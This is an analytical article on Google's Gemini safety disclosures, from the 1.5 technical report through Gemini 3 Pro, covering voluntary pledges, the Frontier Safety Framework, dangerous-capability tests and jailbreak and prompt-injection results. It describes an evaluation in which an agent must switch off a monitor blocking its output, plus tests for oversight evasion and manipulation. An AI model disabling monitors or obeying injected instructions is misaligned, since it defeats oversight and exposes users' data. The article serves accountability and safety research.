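# Google's Gemini 1.5 technical report as a benchmark for frontier safety disclosure

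## What Google promised to publish about its AI models

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models developed by Google's research division, Google DeepMind. In 2024 Google published a long technical report on Gemini 1.5 that described its safety process and gave results from tests for dangerous capabilities. A year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any safety document on that model. Critics accused the company of breaking its public commitments and pointed to the 1.5 report as the last time it had disclosed such results. Whether they were right depends first on what Google had promised to publish and by when.

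### Model cards, technical reports and dangerous-capability tests

A model card is a short document on what a model is for, how its developer tested it and what its known limits are. A technical report is a much longer scientific paper on a whole model family. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company may revise model cards from time to time but publishes a technical report once per family, and that the next one would follow only after the 2.5 series became generally available. In the card's first version, of 16 April 2025, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon". The version of 9 May no longer had that sentence. Google DeepMind's website now refers readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries.

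A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon. For cybersecurity, Google gives the model hacking challenges of graded difficulty and counts how many it solves. For biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, it uses multiple-choice questions and open-ended ones that specialists mark. A model that cannot answer the multiple-choice questions is less likely to be useful to an attacker, but one that can answer them may still fail at the practical steps. A low score also means little if the testers gave the model poor prompts, no tools or only one attempt. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. Without information about it, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's abilities or the way it was tested.

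These tests are separate from routine checks on whether a model produces hate speech or dangerous instructions. Google runs some of the routine checks as assurance evaluations, in which people outside the development team use prompts the team has not seen. Google uses the results to help decide whether to release the model. In external safety testing, Google gives outside groups access to a model to run their own tests.

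Anyone can put questions to a released model, but only the developer sees the internal test results and the reasoning behind the release. In the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Governments could not get this information by themselves. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Kahn reported in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute only wrote standards for companies' own tests. Its British counterpart did evaluate models, but companies shared information with it voluntarily and did not wait for its approval.

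### Three voluntary pledges

In July 2023 Google and six other American companies accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had brokered, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should also include results on dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", which in practice the company decides.

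A model is "within scope" only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the commitments list GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. This could mean the frontier as it stood in July 2023, in which case almost every flagship model since then is in scope. It could also mean the frontier at the time of each release, in which case a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than everything already on the market. The commitments also set no deadline for the report and don't define a release. Fortune (2023) noted that they left open who would hold the companies to account. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

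The second pledge came from the G7 group of large democracies in October 2023. Google was among the companies that committed to follow it, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is broader than the White House text. It calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", whether or not they outperform competing models. The reports should contain details of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, as well as the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The code makes no special exception for dangerous capabilities. But the whole code is "voluntary guidance", companies apply it in proportion to risk, and the report contents it lists are only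 examples, so a company could leave out a particular test and still claim to have followed it. The OECD's reporting framework for monitoring the code is a voluntary survey of companies.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has two paragraphs on disclosure. In paragraph VII, the companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk management, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil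 society help assess their models' risks. A company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so, but not by declining to answer.

Paragraph VII may not require a company to publish a given model's test scores. It covers transparency about how the company implements its procedures, and a company could argue that a general description suffices. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of existing best practices, including reporting publicly on models' capabilities and limitations. The commitments are broader in scope than the White House pledge, because a model counts as frontier AI if it can "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) addresses what to disclose and to whom, which remained an open question.

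None of the three texts sets a deadline for reporting on a new model. The G7 code calls for testing before deployment, and the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but neither text requires the results to be published before release. The only deadline in the Seoul text is for publishing a general safety framework, which was due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company that published a model's results months after launch would defeat much of the purpose of these pledges, since people would be using the model in the meantime with no way to judge its risks, but it would be hard to identify a specific commitment the company had broken.

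The word "release" causes a similar problem. Google brings out models in three stages, called experimental, preview and general availability, and the first two can already be open to the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Many people can therefore be using a model before it is generally available. An ordinary reader of the White House pledge would probably call a preview that anyone can use a public release, but Google tied its technical report to general availability.

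### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's policy for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), specifies when to test a model far more precisely than the pledges do. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes three components: identifying capabilities that could lead to severe harm, testing models periodically for them, and applying safeguards when a model comes close to having them.

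The policy's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are levels of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To define a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause harm in a domain and then the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One cybersecurity CCL was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, and one biosecurity CCL was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Later versions widened biosecurity to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks and changed the other domains.

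Tests happen at intervals, so a model could cross a CCL between two rounds. Google therefore uses an alert threshold, an early-warning level below the CCL. In version 1.0, the company aimed to test whenever a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power into one measure. By Google's rough estimate, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model two to two and a half times as large. The early-warning tests had to be easy enough that a model would "pass" them, and so reach the alert threshold, before it came within one testing interval of the CCL.

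If we ignore fine-tuning and assume that models reach some CCL at an effective compute of *C\**, any model at or above *C\**/6 should set off the alarm. A model with effective compute *C* that does not set it off must therefore be below *C\**/6, so a successor at 6*C*, where the next round of tests is due, is still below *C\**. Google can therefore release intermediate models without a full new round of tests and still expect them to fall short of the CCL. Google later made this argument for Gemini 2.5, based on its tests of Gemini 2.0.

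The reasoning holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, an assumption Google calls "approximate continuity", and only if the tests bring out what a model can really do. In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google made some allowance for both by adding tests for models that show an exceptional jump and by giving models tools and other aids during testing. It also replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with an intention to test "regularly", so outsiders can no longer work out how large the safety margin has to be. Google's description of the margin has changed too. In May 2025 it put the alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), places them "marginally earlier".

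When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, but it does not promise to tell the public. The disclosure clause of version 2.0, which version 3.1 largely repeats, applies only to a model that has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Even then, Google only "aim[s]" to share information with governments. Google could therefore run every test in the FSF on a model without having to share any results outside the company. In a 2026 review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at the research institute GovAI concluded that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

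Version 3.1 is stricter about previews. Google now assesses a new frontier model against the CCLs before its first external deployment, meaning any release outside the company except low-risk ones, such as access for a small number of trusted testers. Under version 2.0, if a model had reached a CCL, Google had to review its safeguards before general availability but not before a preview.

### What the law now requires

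Since 2025 Google has also had legal duties. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The voluntary pledges set no such deadline. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but most of its safety documentation goes to regulators. Under the accompanying code of practice, which Google signed, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models and publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate compliance frameworks for the two regimes,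 while Google appears to rely on the FSF, according to the GovAI review. Neither set of duties applied when Google released Gemini 1.5 or, in March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 1.5 in 2024

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024 as a limited "research release", open to developers through its AI Studio service and to selected cloud customers. According to Kahn, the model performed about as well as Gemini Ultra 1.0, the larger model that Google had released widely a week earlier. Google may therefore not have owed a report on it under the narrow reading of the White House pledge. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the company was keeping its promises to governments about sharing safety information, but did not say whether the British institute had evaluated the model.

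On 14 May 2024, Hassabis announced a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and an improved 1.5 Pro, both in public preview, in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (2024). He also referred readers to an updated version of the Gemini 1.5 technical report. Google therefore published a full report while the models were still in preview, a stage earlier than it later promised for the 2.5 series.

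The first version of the FSF followed on 17 May, and the Seoul commitments on 21 May. The updated report came out three days before the FSF, so Google had not yet published any CCL to compare a model with. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks in the new policy were beyond the capabilities of present-day models, and that Google aimed to implement the policy fully by early 2025.

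## What the Gemini 1.5 report disclosed and concluded

Google's February 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 contained little about safety. In *The One and a Half Gemini*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) summed up its safety section as a statement that Google had followed its procedure, with no detail on methods and with scores much like those of Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the launch announcement, *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis gave two examples of what Google had tested before release: content safety and representational harms, such as stereotyping or worse service for some groups. They promised more tests but mentioned none for dangerous capabilities.

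The report grew from 77 pages in a version of 25 April to 153 in the copy on Google's own server in May, according to Synthedia's *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, which criticised Google for adding material without version numbers. The longer version is the update that Hassabis announced on 14 May, and Mowshowitz's *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024) went through it section by section. It included results for dangerous capabilities. Synthedia compared the two versions on mathematics, instruction-following and expert questions but not on safety, so some of these results may already have been in the April version. They most likely first appeared on 14 May, three months after Google announced the model. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reported that Thomas Woodside, one of Google's later critics, gave the date as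 June 2024, but he may have had a later revision in mind.

### The safety process

In the May version Google described eight steps, which Mowshowitz lists:

1. Google assessed the model's potential impact. It discussed the very long inputs that Gemini 1.5 could handle but found the risks mostly unchanged from earlier models.
2. It set policies on what the model must not produce and goals for what it should do. The policies ruled out sexual abuse of children, personal information that could lead to harm, hate speech, dangerous or malicious content, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice contrary to scientific consensus. The goals were to help the user wherever the policies allowed it and to refuse in a neutral tone.
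3. It trained the model for safety. Developers filtered and tagged the initial training data, then fine-tuned the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its responses.
4. Red teams tried to make the model misbehave.
5. Outside groups evaluated it.
6. Google ran assurance evaluations, which covered both dangerous capabilities and desired behaviour.
7. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a governance body within Google DeepMind, reviewed the model.
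8. Google handed the model over to its product teams.

A year later, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explained how the last three steps fit together. The assurance testers pass only their general findings to the developers, so that nobody can tune a model to the prompts. The results also go to the council before a release and to the product teams, which use them to add protections such as filters. Google wrote that it had run the routine part of these tests on the 2.5 models in line with the 1.5 report, so the procedure had probably changed little between the two reports.

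Mowshowitz asked "Where are the results?" about each of red teaming, external evaluations and assurance evaluations. Google did give some results for the external and assurance evaluations later in the report, but he mentions none in his review specifically for the internal red team. He also argued that the process should have started with a prediction of what the model would be able to do, before any assessment of its impact, because a prediction that turns out far too low is itself a warning. The process included no monitoring during training, which he considered acceptable for the time being but not for more capable models.

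### Everyday safety results

Google reported a large fall in toxic output. It used automatic classifiers instead of human judges to count violations of its content policies. Mowshowitz accepted this as long as people regularly checked samples. He agreed that 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash were the hardest Google models so far to push into giving forbidden answers, but he objected to calling this "safety", since a model that gives polite answers can still be capable of serious harm.

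Google also measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions. It tried attacks at three levels of access. Some attackers saw only the model's answers, others also saw the probabilities behind them, and others could inspect the inner workings of Gemini 1.0 Nano, a small older model. Mowshowitz found little meaningful improvement apart from one gain of 51%, and wrote that a skilled attacker could still break 1.5 Pro within an hour. Google's later tests partly support him. Google used other Gemini models to attack a later version of 1.5 Pro, known as 002, and they got 002 to violate the policy on dangerous content 43.5% of the time, according to *Gemini 2.5*.

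A model that refuses everything would score well on such measures, so Google also tested helpfulness, using questions that look problematic but deserve an answer. Users preferred the 1.5 models' answers to those of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Mowshowitz pointed out that they would have done so anyway, because the newer models were better in general. On questions about images, refusals rose by 7% for "ungrounded" questions and by 60% for "grounded" ones. Mowshowitz wasn't sure what the terms meant. *Gemini 2.5* defines an ungrounded inference as one that the image and the prompt cannot support, such as a guess about a stranger's character, and says that the model should ideally refuse to make it. On that definition, most of the increase was in refusals of questions that the model could properly have answered, as Mowshowitz suspected.

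The weakest results concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email. This matters for Gemini because users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Google wrote some of its attacks by hand and generated others by automated search. Mowshowitz concluded that the models were highly vulnerable, but gave Google credit for publishing the numbers and admitting that it had a lot of work to do. The problem persisted in 1.5 Pro 002. *Gemini 2.5* lists the success rates of three kinds of automated attack on 2.5 Pro and the change from 1.5 Pro 002. Adding the two gives rates of about 88%, 98% and 99% against the older model, in a simulation where the attacker tried to steal private data.

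Google ran two tests for memorised training data, which can raise copyright and privacy problems. In the first, Google gave the model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the model continued it word for word or nearly so. By this measure, the 1.5 models had memorised less than their predecessors. In later comparisons, Google found no highly sensitive personal data in the memorised output of any earlier Gemini model. The second test used an attack that disrupts a model's normal behaviour so that it may emit training text. The attack produced training data about 0.17% of the time, most of it generic and harmless, though Google noted that longer inputs improve the attacker's chances.

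Google looked mainly at speech when it assessed differences between demographic groups. It was concerned that a model might guess a speaker's race or gender from their voice, or understand African American Vernacular English less well than other varieties of English. Google reported that the models did better than its baselines. Mowshowitz found this hard to interpret and doubted that the tests captured the most worrying harms.

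### The five dangerous-capability tests

Google tested 1.5 Pro for five capabilities "relevant to extreme risks", in the words Mowshowitz quotes. They were self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, finding vulnerabilities in code, CBRN knowledge, and persuasion. Google had already published a table of similar tests in the Gemini 1.0 report, *Gemini* (2023). That table includes Gemini Advanced, which launched only in February 2024, so Google probably added the table in a revision.

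Self-proliferation means that an AI agent keeps itself going without human help by earning money, acquiring computing power and starting more copies of itself. In a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong, who works on Google DeepMind's tests for self-proliferation, called it perhaps one of the less likely threats. Google tests the separate skills it would require, with tasks such as building a product that people would pay for. If the testers recorded only whether a model finished a task, they would see nothing but failures until a model succeeded, so they also count the milestones it reaches along the way.

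Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the milestones, noticeably more than earlier models, but it completed no task from start to finish. Mowshowitz noted that on some tasks it had passed all the milestones, presumably in separate runs, and that with enough attempts the results might "get interesting". If the model had an independent 56% chance of passing each milestone, it would complete a task with five milestones in about 5.5% of attempts and a task with ten in about 0.3%. Real milestones vary in difficulty, and a single one that the model can never pass will block the task however often it tries, so the average alone does not show how close the model was to succeeding. Phuong said that, for a finer measure, her team had begun to estimate how much human help an agent needs to finish a task.

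The hacking challenges for offensive cybersecurity are "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated computer system. Mowshowitz reports, without giving scores, that Google found nothing worrying. The challenges use toy vulnerabilities devised mainly for entertainment and training, and Phuong said that they still lacked very difficult problems, near the level at which Google would need to act. Google explains in *Gemini 2.5* that a model that does badly on the challenges cannot carry out whole attacks by itself, but might still speed up a human attacker in phases that the challenges leave out.

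The third test checked whether the model could find security flaws in code, a skill as useful to defenders as to attackers. Google again found no cause for concern, and it found none in the test of CBRN knowledge either. For the 1.0 models, human evaluators had judged the answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google had concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz does not describe the method for 1.5 Pro.

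Persuasion was the only one of the five that Google tested on human participants. They talked with the model in four kinds of exercise, which Phuong describes. In the first, the model tries to build rapport, and the participant rates it afterwards. In the others, it tries to manipulate the participant covertly, keep up a set of lies, or argue openly for something against the participant's interest. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved at building rapport but scored below the older 1.0 Ultra on the other three. Mowshowitz wondered why a generally better model had not gained more. He suspected that the rapport test measures something very close to general ability. If so, progress on it is weak evidence about manipulation in particular.

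Phuong said that scores rose by about 20% on most benchmarks between 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, and by 10% on some measures of persuasion. The two models were only two or three months apart, and a few weeks of deliberate elicitation later added roughly another 30%. She concluded that Google needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action. The expanded report showed that 1.5 Pro had failed to complete the self-proliferation tasks, but readers had no published threshold against which to judge the 56%.

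### Testing by outside groups

Google gave a small number of outside groups access to a February 2024 version of 1.5 Pro for several weeks. Google's account of this testing appears in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024). The groups came from universities, civil society and business, and Google paid them and chose them for their expertise in societal, cyber and CBRN risks. They had "black-box" access, so they could query the model through a chat window or by program but could not examine its inner workings. They could also turn the safety filters down or off. Each group devised its own methods, and some probed the model by hand while others built automated tests. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week.

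The groups wrote their own reports, and Google DeepMind then rated the severity of their findings. The groups reported some representational harms, nothing important on CBRN, and some gains in cybersecurity capability that were judged marginal. Mowshowitz wrote, "And that seems to be it." The groups were only partly independent. They chose the tests, but they regularly checked in with Google's teams for feedback on what to do next, and Google decided how much of their findings to publish.

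Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had at first overlooked this testing and corrected his post after Phuong pointed it out. He still considered the access minimal. Even with the filters off, the testers had a model that Google had trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they could not retrain it. A refusal in such a test may hide an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. Stein-Perlman proposed that developers either switch off each safeguard for the testers or show that users cannot bypass it. Google had published only high-level results and had not named the groups, though the UK's AI Safety Institute was apparently among them. Even so, this and the similar testing of Gemini 1.0 Ultra were the only recent cases he knew of in which an AI company had given an outside evaluator access before deployment.

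By May the tested version was also out of date. When Hassabis announced the new 1.5 Pro, he wrote that Google had significantly improved the model over the preceding months, including in coding, reasoning and planning. Cyberattacks and autonomous action depend on these abilities. The outside groups had therefore tested a weaker model than the one Google was then offering to the public.

### Gaps in coverage

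According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the five internal tests covered only 1.5 Pro's "text-to-text capabilities". They left out images, audio and video, although the ability to take in hours of recordings was one of the model's main selling points. They also left out 1.5 Flash, an omission that is easier to defend because Flash was the smaller and generally weaker model.

The list does not include situational awareness, which Google had tested in the 1.0 models. These tests examined whether a model could reason about the computer systems around it and alter them when it had a reason to. In an example Phuong gave, an agent has to write an angry email containing a swear word, and can do so only if it realises that a monitor is blocking its output and switches the monitor off. In July 2024 she named these tests among the four main kinds that Google was running. Google could therefore have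 tested 1.5 Pro in this way, but either did not do so or left the test off its list.

The five tests also matched the first Frontier Safety Framework only loosely. Persuasion was one of the tests, but the framework had no threshold for it. Mowshowitz took this for an oversight. It may have been deliberate, since Dragan and colleagues wrote that they had picked the four domains in which future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks, and that they expected to add others. Machine-learning research was one of those four domains but not one of the five tests. Google covered some of it under self-proliferation, where it had also examined the 1.0 models' ability to improve themselves.

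Mowshowitz nevertheless called the testing process "robust" and was happy with what Google had done. He based this partly on what people already knew about other GPT-4-class models, which helped a little with almost any activity, but not to an alarming degree. If 1.5 Pro was no more capable than models already in wide use, gaps in its testing were unlikely to hide a catastrophic risk. He was judging whether Google had tested enough for a model of that level, and he expected that to become harder to judge as capabilities advanced.

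## What Google published for Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and later models

Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives the date of each card's latest version. It has no date for the Gemini 1.5 card, and the earliest date for any later Gemini model is 10 April 2025, for the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The card for the larger 2.0 Flash is dated 15 April. Google had released an experimental version of 2.0 Flash to the public in December 2024 and made the model generally available in February 2025, about ten weeks before the card. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card on the list because, according to a footnote, Google only released it as an experimental model.

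### The April 2025 cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is six pages long. It lists six kinds of evaluation and review, including "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations", but gives no results from these. Google promised a technical report on the model family and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. The technical report, which covered the 2.0 and 2.5 models together, came in June 2025, about four months after 2.0 Flash became generally available.

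Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public since 25 March. Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no card on 9 April, a week after a Google spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It compares the model with five competitors on twelve benchmarks of abilities such as mathematics and coding. On dangerous capabilities, it has only the same bullet as the 2.0 Flash card. Readers could learn from this that Google had a procedure for severe risks and had applied it, but not which tests Google had run or how the model had performed. The card does not mention testing by outside groups.

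### Results in late April, May and June

In late April, about a month after the release, Google expanded the card to include results for dangerous capabilities. It updated the card again on 9 May to cover a new version of the model from 6 May. By then the card had grown from seven pages to seventeen. It reported whether the model had reached each CCL in four domains: CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, meaning the risk that a model works against human control. The model had reached none of the CCLs, but it had reached the alert threshold for one of them, "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model that reached this CCL could help attackers cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a model might reach it within months, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

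Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests for the 6 May version. In the other domains, it relied on the March model's results because that model had stayed below the alert thresholds.

The technical report covers versions of 2.5 Pro up to 17 June, so it appeared at least twelve weeks after the first public release. It repeats most of the May card's material on dangerous capabilities and gives more detail on how Google ran the tests. In the cybersecurity tests, the model could run commands and programs, and Google gave it between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge, counting the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about an 18% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty. On a new benchmark's hardest challenges, set at the level of an experienced professional, the March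 model had solved 4 of 12, and the technical report gives 6 of 12. Some of that gain could come from extra attempts, since the May card does not say how many the March model had.

The May card also shows how much elicitation can matter. Its chart of older hacking challenges gives two scores for 1.5 Pro, one from the 1.5 report and a newer one. Google says in a footnote that the model's performance had "increased significantly" since the earlier score, probably through further training and better software around the model. The 2024 score may therefore have understated what an attacker could get out of 1.5 Pro.

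The two documents are harder to reconcile on machine-learning research. Google used five tasks from RE-Bench, a public benchmark of research problems that take a human expert several hours. The May card's summary gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution, but its main text puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the summary figure by another method and apparently did not update the text. In the June report, the model's best runs score between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, which is still below the alert threshold. Google does not say how far above human performance it set the threshold, but explains that it did so because short, self-contained tasks are unusually easy for AI systems.

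For CBRN risks, Google published multiple-choice scores and a qualitative assessment by specialists, who found that some answers were precise and potentially actionable but had gaps at key steps. Google also tested whether the model could evade oversight and judged that it was not capable enough to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

The table compares these documents with the 1.5 report. The entries for the 1.5 report are based on Mowshowitz's review and Google's later accounts. "None" means the document has no results.

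| | 1.5 report, May 2024 | 2.0 Flash card, 15 April 2025 | First 2.5 Pro card, 16 April 2025 | 2.5 Pro card, 9 May 2025 | 2.5 technical report, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | No cause for concern | None | None | CCL not reached | CCL not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Two tests, no cause for concern | None | None | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
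| Self-proliferation | 56% of milestones, no task completed | None | None | None | None |
| Persuasion | Four exercises with human participants | None | None | None | None |
| AI research and development | No separate test | None | None | CCLs not reached | CCLs not reached |
| Deceptive alignment | None | None | None | CCLs not reached | CCLs not reached |
| External testing | Summary of findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned for CBRN, no findings | Summary of findings |
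| Everyday safety scores | Some relative, some absolute | Relative only | Relative only | Relative only | Relative for policy violations, absolute for automated attacks |

Google stopped publishing results on self-proliferation and persuasion because of what its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covered. The first version had an autonomy domain, which included self-proliferation. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, dropped that domain and added deceptive alignment. Neither version had a threshold for persuasion. Google tested the 2.5 models against version 2.0, so the May model card and the June report cover every domain in that version but not every capability in the Gemini 1.5 report.

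### Why a change in score does not give a violation rate

Neither 2.5 Pro card gives the rate at which the model breaks Google's content policies. Both give only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The April and May cards contain such figures for the same March version of 2.5 Pro:

| Change from 1.5 Pro 002 | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
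| Violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely (higher is better) | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Between the two cards, the improvement on text almost doubled and the improvement on images nearly disappeared, although neither model had changed. The figures changed because Google had refined the automatic grader and updated the test questions. Google warned in the May card that the new results were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

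Even if the test had not changed, a reader could not work out how often either model breaks the rules. Google calls the figures absolute increases or decreases, which most likely means percentage points, the unit it uses for the same kind of score in a 2026 card. If the older model's violation rate is *a* and the newer one's is *b*, the April card gives only *b* − *a* = −3.6. The rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.4%, or equally from 40% to 36.4%, which would mean the newer model still breaks the rules in more than a third of the tests. Since *b* cannot be below zero, the reader can infer only that *a* was at least 3.6%. The May card adds a second equation but also two new unknowns, because both models may have different rates on the new test.

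The June report has the same problem. It reports that the final version of 2.5 Pro had 0.9% fewer violations than 1.5 Pro 002 on English text and 1.8% more on images, but the text tests had been updated again. Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The baseline for 2.0 Flash also changed. The April card reports 1% fewer text violations than 1.5 Pro 002, while the June report gives 12.7% fewer than the smaller 1.5 Flash 002.

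The June report does give absolute rates for automated attacks by other Gemini models. The attackers got 1.5 Pro 002 to break the policy on dangerous content in 43.5% of cases and 2.5 Pro in 24.3%, a drop of 19.2 percentage points, or about 44%. In the same table, 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor, 2.0 Flash (26.9% against 25.2%). Ordinary users would not see these rates, since the attackers learned from their successes and kept refining their prompts.

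### External testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The June report was the first of these documents to describe what outside groups had found. Google used much the same arrangements as for Gemini 1.5 and again did not name the groups. The groups tested the 6 May version, which came six weeks after the public began using 2.5 Pro, and did not test the final, generally available version. Google reserved external testing for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, so it did not submit the Flash models.

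The groups found 2.5 Pro much better than 1.5 Pro at cybersecurity tasks, in agreement with Google's own tests. In chemistry and biology, specialists played attackers and tried to build a workable plan with the model's help. They got detailed and often accurate information, but the steps were too general to enable an attack. This check was important for chemistry because Google's own open-ended questions covered only biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another group looked at radicalisation and harm to democracy, for which Google had no matching internal tests. The report describes what that group tested but gives no findings.

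### Gemini 3 Pro and the return of manipulation

Version 3.0 of the FSF, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 22 September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation. This CCL covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for persuasion without setting a threshold, but persuasion was now part of the policy. Deceptive alignment became an exploratory area under the name "misalignment".

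Gemini 3 Pro was the first flagship model after that change. Google released it with a model card on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that month, was the kind of stand-alone report on dangerous capabilities that Google had promised in April.

For the manipulation test, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a position and given optional manipulative techniques. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured their opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly, although Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often. Google DeepMind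 concluded that the results were not close to the alert threshold, but did not publish the threshold.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, against 6 for 2.5 Pro. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, and Google counted both after its specialists judged that the model could probably have solved them properly. The test conditions were also more generous than before, with up to 200 attempts per challenge and access to web search. Because few of the old challenges remained unsolved, Google introduced 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. The model completed none of these, which Google took as confirmation that it was still below the CCL.

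The CBRN result shows that thresholds can change as well as tests. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. Google had rewritten the CCL in between. Under the old definition, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific procedures, so that the attacker became much more able to cause mass casualties. Under the new one, the model's help must add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be so, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference between the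 two results comes from the model and how much from the new definition.

Outside groups also tested this model, again using an earlier version. This time Google explained that it thought this acceptable because its routine tests had shown no material change in capability between that version and the final one. It also summarised external findings on manipulation and machine-learning research. In one external test of about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy, the rate of overtly harmful answers was low, though Google gave no number.

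### Cards that refer to other cards

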